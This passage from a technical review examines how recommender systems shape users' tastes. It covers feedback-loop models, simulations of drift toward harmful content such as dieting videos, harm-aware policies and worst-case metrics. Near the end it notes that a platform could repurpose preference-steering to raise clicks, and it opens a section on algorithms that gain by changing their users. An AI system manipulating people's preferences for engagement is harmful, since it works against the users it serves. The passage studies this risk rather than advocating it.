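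*Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Raja and Vats, 2025) explains that dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of people makes the estimate steadier but adds a small bias. This change can't supply clicks from people who never saw the video. Zhang and colleagues tried this version on their simulated platforms, using the exact propensities. Where the recommender rarely showed some users certain items, the weighted data were only as informative as 5.3% of the same number of ordinary impressions. The error in shape was 0.052, compared with 0.021 for the user adjustment. With five times as many impressions per user, the weighted error fell by about half.

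In real logs, many items probably had little or no chance of being shown. In the Kuaishou data, 1,788 videos reached the 12,472 paired users only through random insertion. A platform can avoid extreme weights by setting the chances itself. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) describes splitting a small share of traffic 50/50 between two ways of handling shopping content, so no response would need a weight above two. The resulting dataset is orders of magnitude smaller than Pinterest's ordinary logs.

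### What random traffic costs

Most random recommendations are poor. The drop in watch ratio from 34% to 13% means people watched about 60% less of a randomly inserted video. The total loss of viewing depends on how many random videos are shown. The food-delivery company iFood randomised 0.5% of its displayed recommendations, according to *Personalized Recommendation of Dish and Restaurant Collections on iFood* (2025), and found that the resulting data improved its model despite their small volume. If a video platform did the same and lost 60% of viewing on those slots, its total viewing would fall by about 0.3%. Kuaishou evidently accepts some loss, because *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes random insertion as a permanent part of Kuaishou's production system, at a deliberately low rate.

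Platforms can show users fewer irrelevant items by randomising less. *ACT* (2025), which tunes the weights in a ranking formula, uses random pairs of items that candidate selection has already chosen. These items are likely to be more relevant, but the data contain no responses to anything candidate selection left out. Other platforms explore selectively. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reserved slots on a large short-video platform for new and little-seen videos similar to what each user had watched. This more than doubled the number of videos that received over 100 positive responses within a week. However, the responses still come from people the system predicted would be interested, so exposure bias remains.

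Random insertion may also show people something unsuitable. The only filtering that Gao and colleagues describe for the Kuaishou pool removed spam such as advertisements, and they don't report whether any user saw a harmful video. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that Pinterest removes low-quality and policy-violating content before it explores new items. A filter like that is an obvious precaution, but random traffic then can't measure how people respond to the content it removes. The filter also can't protect everyone, because a video that breaks no rule may still be bad for a particular person. For example, a uniform draw could show a dieting video to someone with an eating disorder who has pressed "Not Interested" on every previous one.

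Rare harms are the hardest to study with random recommendations. If one video in 10,000 on a platform is seriously harmful, a random pool of 7,583 videos has a 47% chance of containing none, in which case collecting more impressions from that pool won't help. Rare vulnerabilities among users are nearly as hard to study. If one user in 1,000 is at risk from dieting content, the Kuaishou dataset includes about 27 such people, who saw roughly 1,200 random videos between them. If 1% of those videos were about dieting, researchers would have about 12 relevant impressions to analyse. Random videos inserted one at a time also can't reproduce a rabbit hole, where the harm comes from seeing one similar video after another.

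The recommender has already influenced the viewers who receive random videos. If a year of dieting recommendations has made someone keener on dieting, their response to a randomly inserted dieting video already includes that change. Random traffic can correct logged data for the recommender's choices about who saw what, but finding out whether the feed changed people's tastes requires either following them over time under different feeds or modeling how exposure changes interest.

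## Mathematical models of the loop between exposure and interest

Researchers model this loop with one rule for how exposure changes a user's interests and another for what the recommender shows, then calculate how the interests change over time. The results depend heavily on the first rule, and there is little evidence from real users about what it should be.

### How small differences grow

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, give each user an interest score μ for each item or category of items. The score can be any positive or negative number. The chance of a click is

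φ(μ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

so a score of zero means a 50% chance, and a high score means a near-certain click. In their simulation, the score rises by a fixed step δ if the user clicks on the item and falls by δ if the user sees it and doesn't click. An item that the feed leaves out keeps its score.

Suppose a viewer's score for cookery videos rises by 0.05 after each click and falls by 0.05 after each exposure without a click. For a viewer with a 60% chance of clicking, which corresponds to a score of 0.41, the average change per exposure is 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.05 = +0.01. For a viewer with a 40% chance, it is −0.01. The average change gets larger as the click rate moves away from 50%, so the two viewers separate increasingly fast until their click rates approach 100% and 0%.

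| Exposures | Viewer who starts at 60% | Viewer who starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 50 | 79% | 21% |
| 100 | 96% | 4% |

This is an induced concept shift. The table shows only the average change. With chance included, about 3.5% of viewers who start at 60% end up at the bottom because they happened not to click on several early videos. A viewer who starts at 50% is equally likely to end up at the top or the bottom, so two people who start with identical tastes can end up with opposite ones.

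Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if their distance from the starting point grows without limit. They measure distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each score, so growing dislike counts as much as growing enthusiasm. Under weak degeneracy, the distance eventually passes any given limit but may fall back below it, while under strong degeneracy it eventually stays above it.

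Weak degeneracy follows if interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a threshold and some chance of falling when it is below. Strong degeneracy also requires that each change in interest is limited in size, and that interest rises on average when it is high and falls on average when it is low. The cookery example meets all these conditions.

A viewer can be weakly degenerate without their interest becoming extreme in any realistic amount of time. Suppose a viewer gets bored, so that a click lowers interest by 0.05 and ignoring a video raises it by 0.05. The click rate then stays near 50% and is between 39% and 61% about 95% of the time. This viewer still counts as weakly degenerate because a long enough run of chance outcomes will eventually push interest past any limit, though reaching an extreme level would take far longer than a human lifetime.

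The same issue affects the paper's simulation, which draws each item's step at random between −0.01 and 0.01. A negative step follows the boredom rule. Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item moves to an extreme, but their strong result covers only items with a positive step, about half of them.

### Echo chamber and filter bubble

People often use "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" interchangeably, but Jiang and colleagues distinguish them. They define an echo chamber as the growth or decline of a user's interest with repeated exposure, and a filter bubble as the system showing a limited selection. To isolate the echo chamber, they imagine a feed that shows one item forever, so the recommender has nothing to choose. If the user's interest still becomes extreme, the cause is the user's own response to exposure.

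The recommender affects how fast this happens. A feed that shows the same five of 100 videos in every round gives each of those five 100 exposures in 100 rounds, while a feed that picks five at random each round needs about 2,000 rounds to give each video 100 exposures. In the cookery example, the viewer reaches the same extreme with either feed.

Jiang and colleagues compared five policies with 100 items and five slots over 5,000 rounds, averaging over 30 runs.

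| Policy | What it recommends | Speed of degeneration |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | The items with the largest steps | Fastest by far |
| Oracle | The items the user likes most at the moment, known exactly | Second |
| Thompson sampling | The items that score highest when it draws a plausible click rate for each | Third |
| Upper confidence bound | Every item once, then those with high or uncertain click rates | Fourth |
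| Random | Any five items | Slowest |

The optimal oracle also collects the most clicks in the long run, because it picks the items whose appeal grows fastest with exposure. The ordinary oracle, which predicts perfectly but doesn't pick items to change users' interests, collects the second most. A later section covers whether a real system could learn to pick items as the optimal oracle does.

Exploration usually slows degeneration, but a little of it can speed degeneration up. Without noise, the oracle keeps recommending the five items that started highest, some of which have small steps. When Jiang and colleagues added a little random noise to its scores, it began recommending items with larger steps, and degeneration sped up. Adding more noise then slowed degeneration.

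New items also help, because they reduce how often any one item comes up. When the pool grew by 500 items over 10,000 rounds, random choice stopped degenerating, and the upper-confidence-bound policy nearly stopped. Thompson sampling needed five new items every round to stop, as many as it showed. Both oracles degenerated at every growth rate tested. This remedy seems to assume that users' interest is in individual items. On a video platform, a user who sees a hundred new dieting videos is still exposed to dieting a hundred times, and the number of topics grows far more slowly than the number of videos.

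Exploration has a drawback beyond the lost viewing described in the previous section. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that too much novelty can tire users and send them back to familiar content, and that the limit varies by user. A rate of exploration that protects some users may therefore drive others away.

### Preference amplification at Facebook

Jiang and colleagues treat items as independent, so watching one cookery video has no effect on interest in another. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues object in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021) that recommenders work by generalising from one item to similar ones. Their model uses matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers, as in the matching term of the Netflix model. If *u* is the user's list and *x* is the item's, the score is s = u · x, and the system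 estimates the chance of a like as φ(s).

The system then picks an item at random, with better odds for higher scores:

chance of showing x = e^(βs) / (sum of e^(βs) over all items)

At β = 0 every item is equally likely to appear, and at very high β only the top item does. After each response, the system adjusts the user's list to reduce its prediction error.

The drift assumption is that people's true reactions are always somewhat more extreme than the system's estimate:

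true chance of a like = φ(s) + γ · α · r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 · s · e^(−s²)

The sensitivity γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how easily the user is influenced. The factor α, which equals 1 − φ(s) for positive scores and φ(s) for negative ones, keeps the result between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.5, an item with an estimated chance of 60% has an actual chance of 76%, and one with an estimate of 40% has an actual chance of 24%. The drift is strongest at an estimate of about 67% and almost disappears by 95%, on the reasoning that someone with a firm opinion has little left to reinforce.

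*When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a summary for general readers, calls this a "slight inclination" to reinforce one's opinion, but a gap of 16 percentage points is not slight. Even at the lowest sensitivity simulated, 0.2, the gap at an estimate of 60% is over six points. Kalimeris and colleagues chose these values rather than estimating them from users.

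### When preferences amplify

Because of the drift, the system gets more likes than it expected on items with positive scores and fewer on items with negative scores. On average, each update changes the user's list to

u + η × (sum over all items of: chance of showing x × [true chance − φ(s)] × x)

where η is the learning rate. The bracket always has the same sign as the score, so the update moves *u* further in the direction it already points. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the length of *u* increases at every update under two conditions. The user must start with some preference, however small, and the items must vary along every dimension of taste in the model. The only fixed point is a user with no preferences at all, and any small preference is enough to move away from it.

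A length that always increases can still increase very slowly. In an example with one item, one feature, a sensitivity of 0.5 and a learning rate of 1, the system's estimate climbs from 60% to 88% in about 50 updates but needs several thousand more to reach 95%. In practice, such a user would look stable. Kalimeris and colleagues leave the speed of amplification as an open question.

They also claim that if the features are uncorrelated, the score of every item moves away from zero. Their proof works only when there are no more items than features, which is never true of a real catalogue. Three items spaced evenly around a circle, with two features, give a counterexample in which a strong interest can weaken a mild one. At β = 2, the score of a mildly liked item can fall from 0.284 to 0.275 in one update, because the item that the feed shows most moves the user's list in another direction.

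Their simulations used 15 features and either 100,000 artificial items or real ratings of films and of songs from the Yahoo! survey described in the previous section. The average chance of a like moved toward 1 for items with positive scores and toward 0 for the rest. Recommendations concentrated on the items most similar to the user's initial tastes, especially at high β. But the real ratings set only the starting point, and the drift formula produced every later change. In a more realistic version, where the system learned from random responses to 30 items at a time, the narrowing was less clear and varied widely between runs.

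A platform could look for this pattern in its calibration figures. In the example above, the ratio of predicted to observed likes is 0.79 for the liked item and 1.67 for the disliked one. These errors can cancel out in the overall ratio, so the platform would need separate figures by topic and user group. Errors that recur in the same direction after every retraining would be a reason to investigate. They wouldn't prove that the recommender was responsible, since a topic becoming popular for reasons unrelated to the recommender produces the same errors.

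### Remedies and their costs

Kalimeris and colleagues first tried removing problematic items for everyone. For a simulated user already interested in such items, the chance of seeing one kept rising even when only 0.1% of the catalogue was problematic. Removal also takes items away from people they don't harm, which is hard to justify when the items break no rule.

Another remedy is to make the system learn more slowly from each response. In the simulations, this reduced both the growth of preferences and the narrowing of the feed, but the model almost guarantees that result because it calculates the user's true reactions from the system's estimate. If the estimate stops changing, the simulated user's preferences stop changing too. A real person's preferences could keep changing as they watched, even if the system learned nothing. Slow learning would also leave recommendations out of date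 for anyone whose tastes had changed for other reasons.

Facebook couldn't easily change the learning rate of its production system, so the team tested a third remedy, personal demotion. A classifier identified videos with borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. If such videos averaged more than 25% of what a user saw over a week, the system multiplied the videos' scores by 0.1 for that user. The experiment ran for three weeks with 37,000 users in each group. Treated users saw progressively fewer borderline videos than the control group, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

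This result is useful to a platform deciding whether it can demote such content without losing engagement. It doesn't show that users' interests had drifted, because the experiment measured what they saw and did, and some may have arrived with a strong interest or none. The fall in exposure follows directly from the demotion. Kalimeris and colleagues describe the evidence that demotion doesn't reduce engagement as preliminary. Three weeks is short, and a classifier that wrongly flagged swimming lessons, for example, would suppress something a user had good reason to watch.

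### When exposure causes boredom

Both models assume that exposure strengthens whatever inclination a person already has. But exposure can also weaken interest, as when people tire of a hit song they have heard too often. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) models interest that falls with repeated exposure and recovers during a break. A recommender that accounted for this would rotate its topics. The paper presents satiation as one plausible pattern among several, and mentions brand loyalty as a case where exposure increases interest.

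*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) simulates three psychological effects on preferences, and none of the results looks much like a steady drift toward an extreme. Mere exposure, where people come to like what they see often, made preferences circle. Operant conditioning, where people learn from rewards, made preferences oscillate. Hedonic adaptation, where people get used to things, pulled preferences back toward where they began.

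People also lose interest suddenly, for instance because they have found the recipe they wanted. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, added this to Jiang's model. Random noise that was equally likely to raise or lower a user's interest didn't stop the loop, but occasional resets did limit it. Suppose each exposure in the cookery example has a 10% chance of returning the viewer to indifference. An average of nine exposures pass between resets, so interest averages at most 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, which gives a click rate of about 61%. If the chance is 1%, the limit is 4.95, which gives a click rate above 99%. This limit depends on how often people lose interest, and Khritankov and Pilkevich had no data on that.

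Changing the assumed direction of the drift makes an even bigger difference. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) assume that each exposure moves the user's preferences part of the way toward the item, whatever the user's response. These moves get smaller over time because established tastes tend to be more stable. Preferences therefore stay within the range of the available items and eventually settle.

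Where they settle depends on how much the recommender explores. Put one item at −1 and another at +1, and let *a* measure how strongly the recommender favours the item with the higher predicted rating. The resting points solve

y = tanh(a · y)

When *a* is below 1, the only solution is 0, so everyone's preferences end up in the middle, wherever they started. When *a* is 2, preferences settle near −0.96 or +0.96, usually on the side where they started. The middle is still a solution, but it is unstable, which contradicts the paper's claim that all resting points are stable. The general finding still holds, and it complicates exploration as a remedy, because heavy exploration in this model prevents polarisation by giving everyone the same preferences.

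A version of the model with many users shows how a feed could drift toward items unrelated to someone's tastes. In one simulation, a user who made 2% of visits had a similar profile to one who made 49%. The system had too little data to tell them apart, so it gave them similar recommendations, and the rare visitor's preferences came to match the frequent visitor's. When the rare visitor came more often, the system recommended different items to each user and their preferences diverged. People with unusual tastes who visit rarely may be the most exposed to this drift.

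### What experiments on people have measured

*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether preferences stay fixed by asking online workers to read comics from five series and rate each comic from 1 to 9. Two groups got the same number of comics from each series, but in different orders. For one series, the average rating differed by 0.57 points between the two orders (95% interval 0.30 to 0.84), although the session lasted under 30 minutes. Earlier recommendations can therefore change how people rate later ones. The researchers chose comics partly because few people have strong feelings about them, so the effect on music or politics could be smaller. If the difference fades by the next day, it also wouldn't produce the long-run drift in the models.

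*SimUSER* (2025) tested the effect of exposure on 50 software agents driven by a language model. The recommender offered them only action and horror films, and they rated those genres higher as they scrolled, particularly after 20 pages. This matches the mere-exposure rule, but language models are trained on text that describes this effect, so the agents may have reproduced it from that text rather than behaved as real viewers would.

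Netflix has run a much larger experiment on real people. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more titles of one kind, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of others. The experiment measures how recommendations affect what people choose while they are seeing them. It was not designed to test whether users still preferred those titles after their feeds returned to normal.

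*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment that a later section covers in detail, followed users after a campaign ended and found that their engagement had changed. The paper attributes the change to what the algorithm had learned about them. If so, the feed shifted more than people's tastes did. The paper doesn't estimate the drift per exposure.

An experiment could estimate the step in the reinforcement model. A platform would show one group 100 extra cookery videos over a few weeks and show another group none. It would then return both groups to the same feed, wait for temporary boredom to pass, and insert one random cookery video for each user. If the step is 0.05, viewers in the first group who started with a 60% click rate should end at about 96%, and a few dozen people would be enough to show the difference. If the step is 0.005, they should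 end at about 63%, and the platform would need roughly 5,000 people per group to detect the difference reliably. A fall below 60% would be evidence for boredom. This is a small experiment for a platform with millions of users, but nobody should run it with potentially harmful content such as dieting videos.

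## Simulated users who drift toward popular or harmful items

Researchers can study drift toward harmful items by simulating users. They give thousands of simulated users a rule for choosing items, let a recommendation algorithm decide what each one sees, and check which items end up in their histories. The models in the previous section mostly follow one user at a time, but simulating a whole population also shows how one group's behaviour affects what the algorithm recommends to another.

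### Twenty rounds of film recommendations

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with MovieLens 1M, a public dataset of about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, they trained an algorithm on 80% of the ratings and had it recommend a list of films to every user. Each simulated user picked a film from the list and was most likely to pick one near the top. The researchers used a formula to give the film a star rating, and added the film to the user's profile if it wasn't already there. The next round started with the enlarged profiles.

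The researchers tested three algorithms. MostPopular recommends the most popular films a user hasn't seen, UserKNN relies on the ratings of the 50 most similar users, and BPR describes each user and film by a list of 50 numbers. The average popularity of the recommended films rose over the rounds with all three. The rise looked steepest for BPR, which recommended a fairly wide range of films at first and a narrower range later.

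Users' recorded tastes moved as well. The researchers calculated each genre's share of a user's profile and measured drift from the starting shares with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

sum over genres of: old share × ln(old share / new share)

A profile that shifts from 60% romance and 40% action to 50% romance and 50% action scores 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.02. The population stability index, described earlier as a drift alarm, adds this score to the score calculated with the old and new profiles swapped.

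Women's profiles changed significantly more than men's. Women made up 28% of the users and gave 25% of the ratings. Over the simulation rounds, the mix of genres in women's profiles moved closer to that of the whole starting population, whose ratings came mostly from men. The mix in men's profiles moved slightly away from it. For a woman who had mostly rated romances, this is a drift toward unrelated items.

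Mansoury and colleagues attribute the difference to women being the minority, since the algorithms learned what to recommend mainly from men. Profile size may also have contributed. The average woman had rated 144 films and the average man 174. If each user added one film in each of the 20 rounds, the new films would make up 12% of the average woman's final profile and 10% of the average man's. The researchers suggest grouping users by profile size in future work, which would help separate the two explanations.

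They also stress that the system's record of people's tastes drifts, not the tastes themselves. Their simulated users chose films only by their place in the list, whether or not the films suited them. Real viewers would presumably skip some unsuitable films, and the algorithm could learn from that.

Users can drift toward popular items without narrowing the range of what they each consume. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes earlier research in which recommenders led individuals to explore more while concentrating overall demand on fewer items. If a jazz listener and a folk listener both take up the same chart hits, each one's history becomes more varied, but the two become more alike. A platform that measured only the variety within each user's history would see this as an improvement.

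### How mixed viewers carry harmful items

The same process can spread harmful items. Suppose Ana watches only healthy recipes, Ben watches the same recipes and some crash-diet videos, and Carla watches crash-diet videos and videos that praise starvation. Collaborative filtering recommends what similar users watched, without using information about what the videos contain, so it recommends a crash-diet video to Ana, whose history resembles Ben's. If she watches it, her history also begins to resemble Carla's, and the algorithm becomes more likely to recommend videos that praise starvation.

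Coppolillo, Mungari and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Drift*, simulated this with 2,000 artificial users. They labelled half the items harmful and half neutral, where "harmful" could stand for violence, misinformation or anything else a platform might worry about. They then divided users by the harmful share of their history:

| Class | Harmful share of history |
|---|---|
| Non-radicalised | 0–20% |
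| Semi-radicalised | Between 20% and 80% |
| Radicalised | 80–100% |

The semi-radicalised users have the same role as Ben. The researchers built the data so that this group shared items with both other groups, which otherwise had little in common.

At each step, a simulated user may ignore the recommendations and choose from the whole catalogue, with a probability called resistance. A user who looks at the list either follows the algorithm's scores, with a probability called inertia, or chooses by their own preferences. A small random factor represents misclicks and friends' suggestions. Each run lasts 100 steps, and the researchers repeated it 50 times for each user. They compared the results with an "organic" version in which users chose without a recommender.

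The algorithm, RecVAE, is a neural network that uses a user's history to predict what they will choose. The researchers trained it once and then fed it each user's growing history without retraining, so a user's choices affect only their own later recommendations. Mansoury's simulation retrains the model each round on what all users have accepted, so one user's choices can also affect what others are recommended.

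### Two measures of drift

Coppolillo and colleagues propose two measures. Delta Target Consumption (DTC) is the harmful share of a user's history after the simulation minus the harmful share before it:

DTC = (harmful items after / all items after) − (harmful items before / all items before)

If someone starts with 20 items, 2 of them harmful, and adds 100 more, 30 of them harmful, the harmful share rises from 10% to 32/120, or 26.7%. The DTC is therefore +16.7 percentage points.

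The Algorithmic Drift Score (ADS) measures whether a user tends to move into harmful items and stay there. The researchers count how often the user goes from each item to each other item, turn the counts into probabilities, and follow a random walk along them. Let P(n→h) be the chance that a walk starting on a neutral item ends on a harmful one, and define the other three chances in the same way. The score is

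ADS = P(h→h) · P(n→h) − P(n→n) · P(h→n)

The score runs from −1, where every walk ends on a neutral item, to 1, where every walk ends on a harmful one. If 70% of a user's walks from harmful items and 20% of their walks from neutral items end on harmful items, the score is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.10. If those shares rise to 80% and 40%, the score becomes 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.20.

Because every walk ends on one kind of item or the other, the formula simplifies to P(h→h) + P(n→h) − 1. The score therefore measures where the user is now, not how far they have moved. A user who moves from −0.8 to 0 has changed a great deal, although Coppolillo and colleagues write that a score of zero means preferences haven't changed. The score measures drift only when compared with a baseline, such as the organic version in their main comparison.

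### Which populations drift

The researchers tried three populations and expected more drift where there were more mixed viewers.

| Non-radicalised | Semi-radicalised | Radicalised | Drift compared with no recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 5% | Strongest |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | Weaker |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | Almost none |

Non-radicalised users drifted toward harmful items, and radicalised users drifted toward neutral ones. This is expected from collaborative filtering, which can recommend Ben's recipes to Carla just as it recommends his crash diets to Ana. Drift was stronger when resistance was low and inertia was high.

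The interpretation is less certain, because adding mixed viewers also made the other two groups smaller. The first population has 100 non-radicalised users and 1,800 mixed ones. These 100 may have drifted because mixed viewers link them to the harmful items, or because a small group drifts toward the majority, as the women in the film simulation did. A fourth population with 5% non-radicalised, 5% mixed and 90% radicalised users would help distinguish these explanations.

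Increasing the random factor slightly raised harmful consumption among non-radicalised users but left their ADS unchanged. Half the catalogue was harmful, so random choices were harmful about half the time, which would raise the harmful share for a user whose history was 10% harmful. A platform that tracked only consumption could mistake this increase for a change in taste.

The published formula for users' own preferences gives the highest probability to the items farthest from their tastes. This is presumably a misprint, but if the code uses the same formula, the organic baseline is wrong. The 2024 results also cover only one algorithm, RecVAE, on artificial data, so they can't show whether it causes more drift than other methods. The 2025 journal version of *Algorithmic Drift* adds real-world datasets.

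### When the harm is outside the platform

*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that a platform's recommendations could cause harm even if it removed every harmful item. In the paper's model, the recommender never shows a harmful item, but a user can reject its suggestions and find one elsewhere. Three of the paper's six authors worked at Meta.

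As in the Facebook model described earlier, lists of numbers describe the user (*u*) and each item (*v*). The item's score is s = e^(v · u), and the chance that the user clicks on one of the recommended items is

total score of the recommended items / (that total + c)

where a higher *c* makes users harder to please. Users who reject the recommendations choose from everything available, on or off the platform, with odds in proportion to the scores. The policy should maximise

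f = chance of a click − λ × chance of a harmful choice

where λ sets how much the platform cares about harm.

If tastes never change, the best policy is to recommend whatever the user is most likely to click on, however large λ is, because each click keeps the user away from harmful items elsewhere. So a platform that added a penalty for harm but assumed its users' tastes were fixed would make the same recommendations as it would without the penalty.

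The result changes once watching an item alters tastes. Chee and colleagues assume that each choice moves the user's list toward the chosen item:

new u = β × (inherent tastes) + α × (chosen item) + (1 − α − β) × (old u)

If the policy stays the same, the average user eventually reaches a stationary point, where the pull of the chosen items balances the pull of inherent tastes and *u* stops changing. The policy should maximise *f* at that point.

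An invented example shows why the two answers differ. Cooking videos are at −1 on a line, dieting videos are at +1, and a starvation video, available only outside the platform, is at +2. A viewer starts at +0.5. In this example, c is 1, β is 0.15, and α is 0.5 for ordinary items and 0.25 for harmful ones. The platform always recommends the same kind of video.

| Recommended | Clicks at first | Harmful choices at first | Clicks once settled | Harmful choices once settled |
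|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dieting | 62% | 21% | 72% | 19% |
| Cookery | 38% | 34% | 60% | 7% |

At first, recommending cookery leads to more harm, because the viewer rejects it more often and looks elsewhere, so a short test would favour recommending dieting. Later, the viewer's tastes have moved toward cookery, and the starvation video attracts them less. The platform gives up 12 percentage points of clicks to avoid 12 or 13 points of harm, so it should recommend cookery if λ is above about 1.

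Finding the best policy for a large catalogue is harder. Chee and colleagues prove that alternating between finding the best recommendations for current tastes and calculating where tastes would then settle can produce an arbitrarily bad policy. Each round assumes that tastes are fixed, so it ignores λ. Their own method calculates how a small change in the policy would move the stationary point, then adjusts the policy to improve *f*.

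They also prove that a unique stationary point exists if the item vectors are short enough. This condition limits the product of the user vector's length and the item vector's length. Their proposed rescaling leaves that product unchanged, so they are wrong that it can always satisfy the condition. In their experiments, they instead checked that users settled within about 0.001 of the calculated point.

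### The film experiment

Chee and colleagues tested the method on ratings from MovieLens and parental-guide ratings from IMDb. They counted a film as harmful if IMDb rated it "Severe" for sex, violence, profanity, drugs or frightening scenes. For each of five genres, they took 100 users and the 100 films with the most ratings, and recommended one film at a time. The ratings set only the users' starting tastes, and the model simulated everything afterward. Each cell gives the chance of a click, followed by the chance of a harmful choice, once tastes have settled.

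| Genre | New method | Repeated method | Best for starting tastes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 81.0% / 5.5% | 77.4% / 7.0% | 77.8% / 7.1% | 48.7% / 16.2% |
| Adventure | 67.6% / 4.1% | 66.6% / 4.5% | 64.5% / 4.8% | 30.3% / 9.5% |
| Comedy | 71.7% / 4.5% | 68.4% / 5.4% | 64.5% / 6.2% | 30.6% / 11.6% |
| Fantasy | 64.9% / 3.4% | 66.2% / 3.4% | 60.3% / 4.0% | 22.3% / 8.2% |
| Sci-fi | 81.2% / 3.7% | 74.2% / 5.5% | 74.9% / 5.4% | 38.5% / 12.9% |

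Chee and colleagues report an improvement of up to 77%, which compares *f* with random recommendations for science fiction. In that genre, the improvement over the best policy for starting tastes, which is closer to what a platform would otherwise do, is 37%. In fantasy, the repeated method gets more clicks than the new method with about the same harm, although Chee and colleagues state that the new method gets more clicks and less harm than its competitors in every genre.

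The experiment hardly tests the trade-off between clicks and harm. λ was 100, so reducing harm by one percentage point counted as much as increasing clicks by 100 points. None of the four policies is designed to maximize clicks after tastes settle. Such a policy would get at least as many clicks as the new method, and the difference would be the clicks lost by reducing harm.

The simulation also assumes that tastes drift extremely fast. With α at 0.5, the last film someone watched accounts for half of their tastes. If tastes move more slowly or return more strongly to where they began, the new method offers less benefit. The method works by deliberately changing what people like. Steering someone from dieting to cookery may be welcome, but a platform that set λ to zero could use the same calculation to make its users click more.

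### What the simulations leave open

A simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce an effect. Coppolillo and colleagues show that a recommender with no labels for harm, no retraining and no preference for extreme content can still lead people toward harmful items. Drift therefore does not require a biased algorithm or a platform that intends it.

How common such drift is depends on numbers the researchers chose. In the drift simulation, half the catalogue is harmful, and users pick from the recommended list at least 90% of the time. The press estimate mentioned earlier, that Netflix's recommender drove 60% of rentals, would correspond to a resistance of about 0.4, four times the highest value tested. Resistance could be close to zero for a feed that plays videos automatically. A platform could use its logs to measure the harmful share of its catalogue, its users' resistance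 and the share of mixed viewers, then rerun the simulation with those values.

Language-model agents such as those in *SimUSER* replace a short written rule for choosing items with one that nobody can inspect, so it is harder to tell which of the simulation's assumptions produced a result.

Simulations also leave out most of a person's life. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that documented cases of radicalisation involving recommendations also include chat rooms, personal relationships, the person's own searches and life circumstances. Its review found that larger studies of whether recommenders radicalise people were too weakly designed to provide good evidence.

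### Watching the worst-affected users

According to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, product teams often set numerical limits on how far a new change may worsen an existing metric. If the metric is an average over all users, it can improve while some people's feeds get much worse. For example, if a platform with 1,000 users changes its ranking formula, the average could improve even if the change harms the 50 users who are vulnerable to dieting content.

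| Harmful share of the feed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 950 ordinary users | 1% | 0.5% |
| 50 vulnerable users | 5% | 12% |
| Average of all users | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Average of the worst-affected 5% | 5% | 12% |

The overall average falls slightly, so the change passes. The average of the worst-affected 5% more than doubles.

The last row is a conditional value at risk, a measure that averages only the worst outcomes. In a 2020 workshop paper, Singh and colleagues proposed applying it to recommenders. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), their method trains a recommender to collect positive feedback while limiting users' cumulative exposure to health risk. Cumulative exposure matters because one dieting video may do a person little harm, while 200 could make them ill.

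The size of the worst-affected group matters too. If 5 of its 50 users had feeds that were 40% harmful and the other 45 had feeds that were 3% harmful, the group's average would be 6.7%, which matches no user's feed. A platform looking for rare, severe harm would need to average over a smaller group, or over several groups of different sizes.

Chance also affects which users fall in the worst-affected 5%. If every user has the same 1% chance of a harmful video at each impression, harmful videos will still make up an average of about 3.4% of this group's impressions after 100 impressions per user, and about 1.7% after 1,000. The platform should therefore measure exposure over long periods and compare the worst-affected 5% with the worst-affected 5% of a hold-out group, where chance has the same effect.

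Even this comparison can miss drift. Coppolillo's first population has 100 non-radicalised users, 1,800 mixed ones and 100 radicalised ones. Suppose the harmful share rises from 10% to 30% in the first group, stays at 50% in the second, and falls from 90% to 70% in the third. The overall average stays at 50%, and the average of the worst-affected 5% falls from 90% to 70%, even though the harmful share has tripled for the 100 non-radicalised users.

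To catch this, the platform could group users by what they watched before the change, then compare each group with similar users in the hold-out group. The non-radicalised users would then show a rise of 20 points. A group's average could still hide individuals whom the change harmed. Li, Wu and Shi (2026) warn in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a policy that is best on average may be worse for some individuals. They define harm by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise. A platform can't observe both outcomes because each person sees only one version of the feed at a time.

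## Algorithms that gain by changing their users

In most of the models and simulations so far, the recommender changed people's tastes or histories but had nothing to gain from doing so. The optimal oracle in Jiang's model did gain, but only because the researchers had given it the rate at which each item's appeal would grow with exposure. A real system would have to learn these rates from data, and its training would have to reward it for using them.

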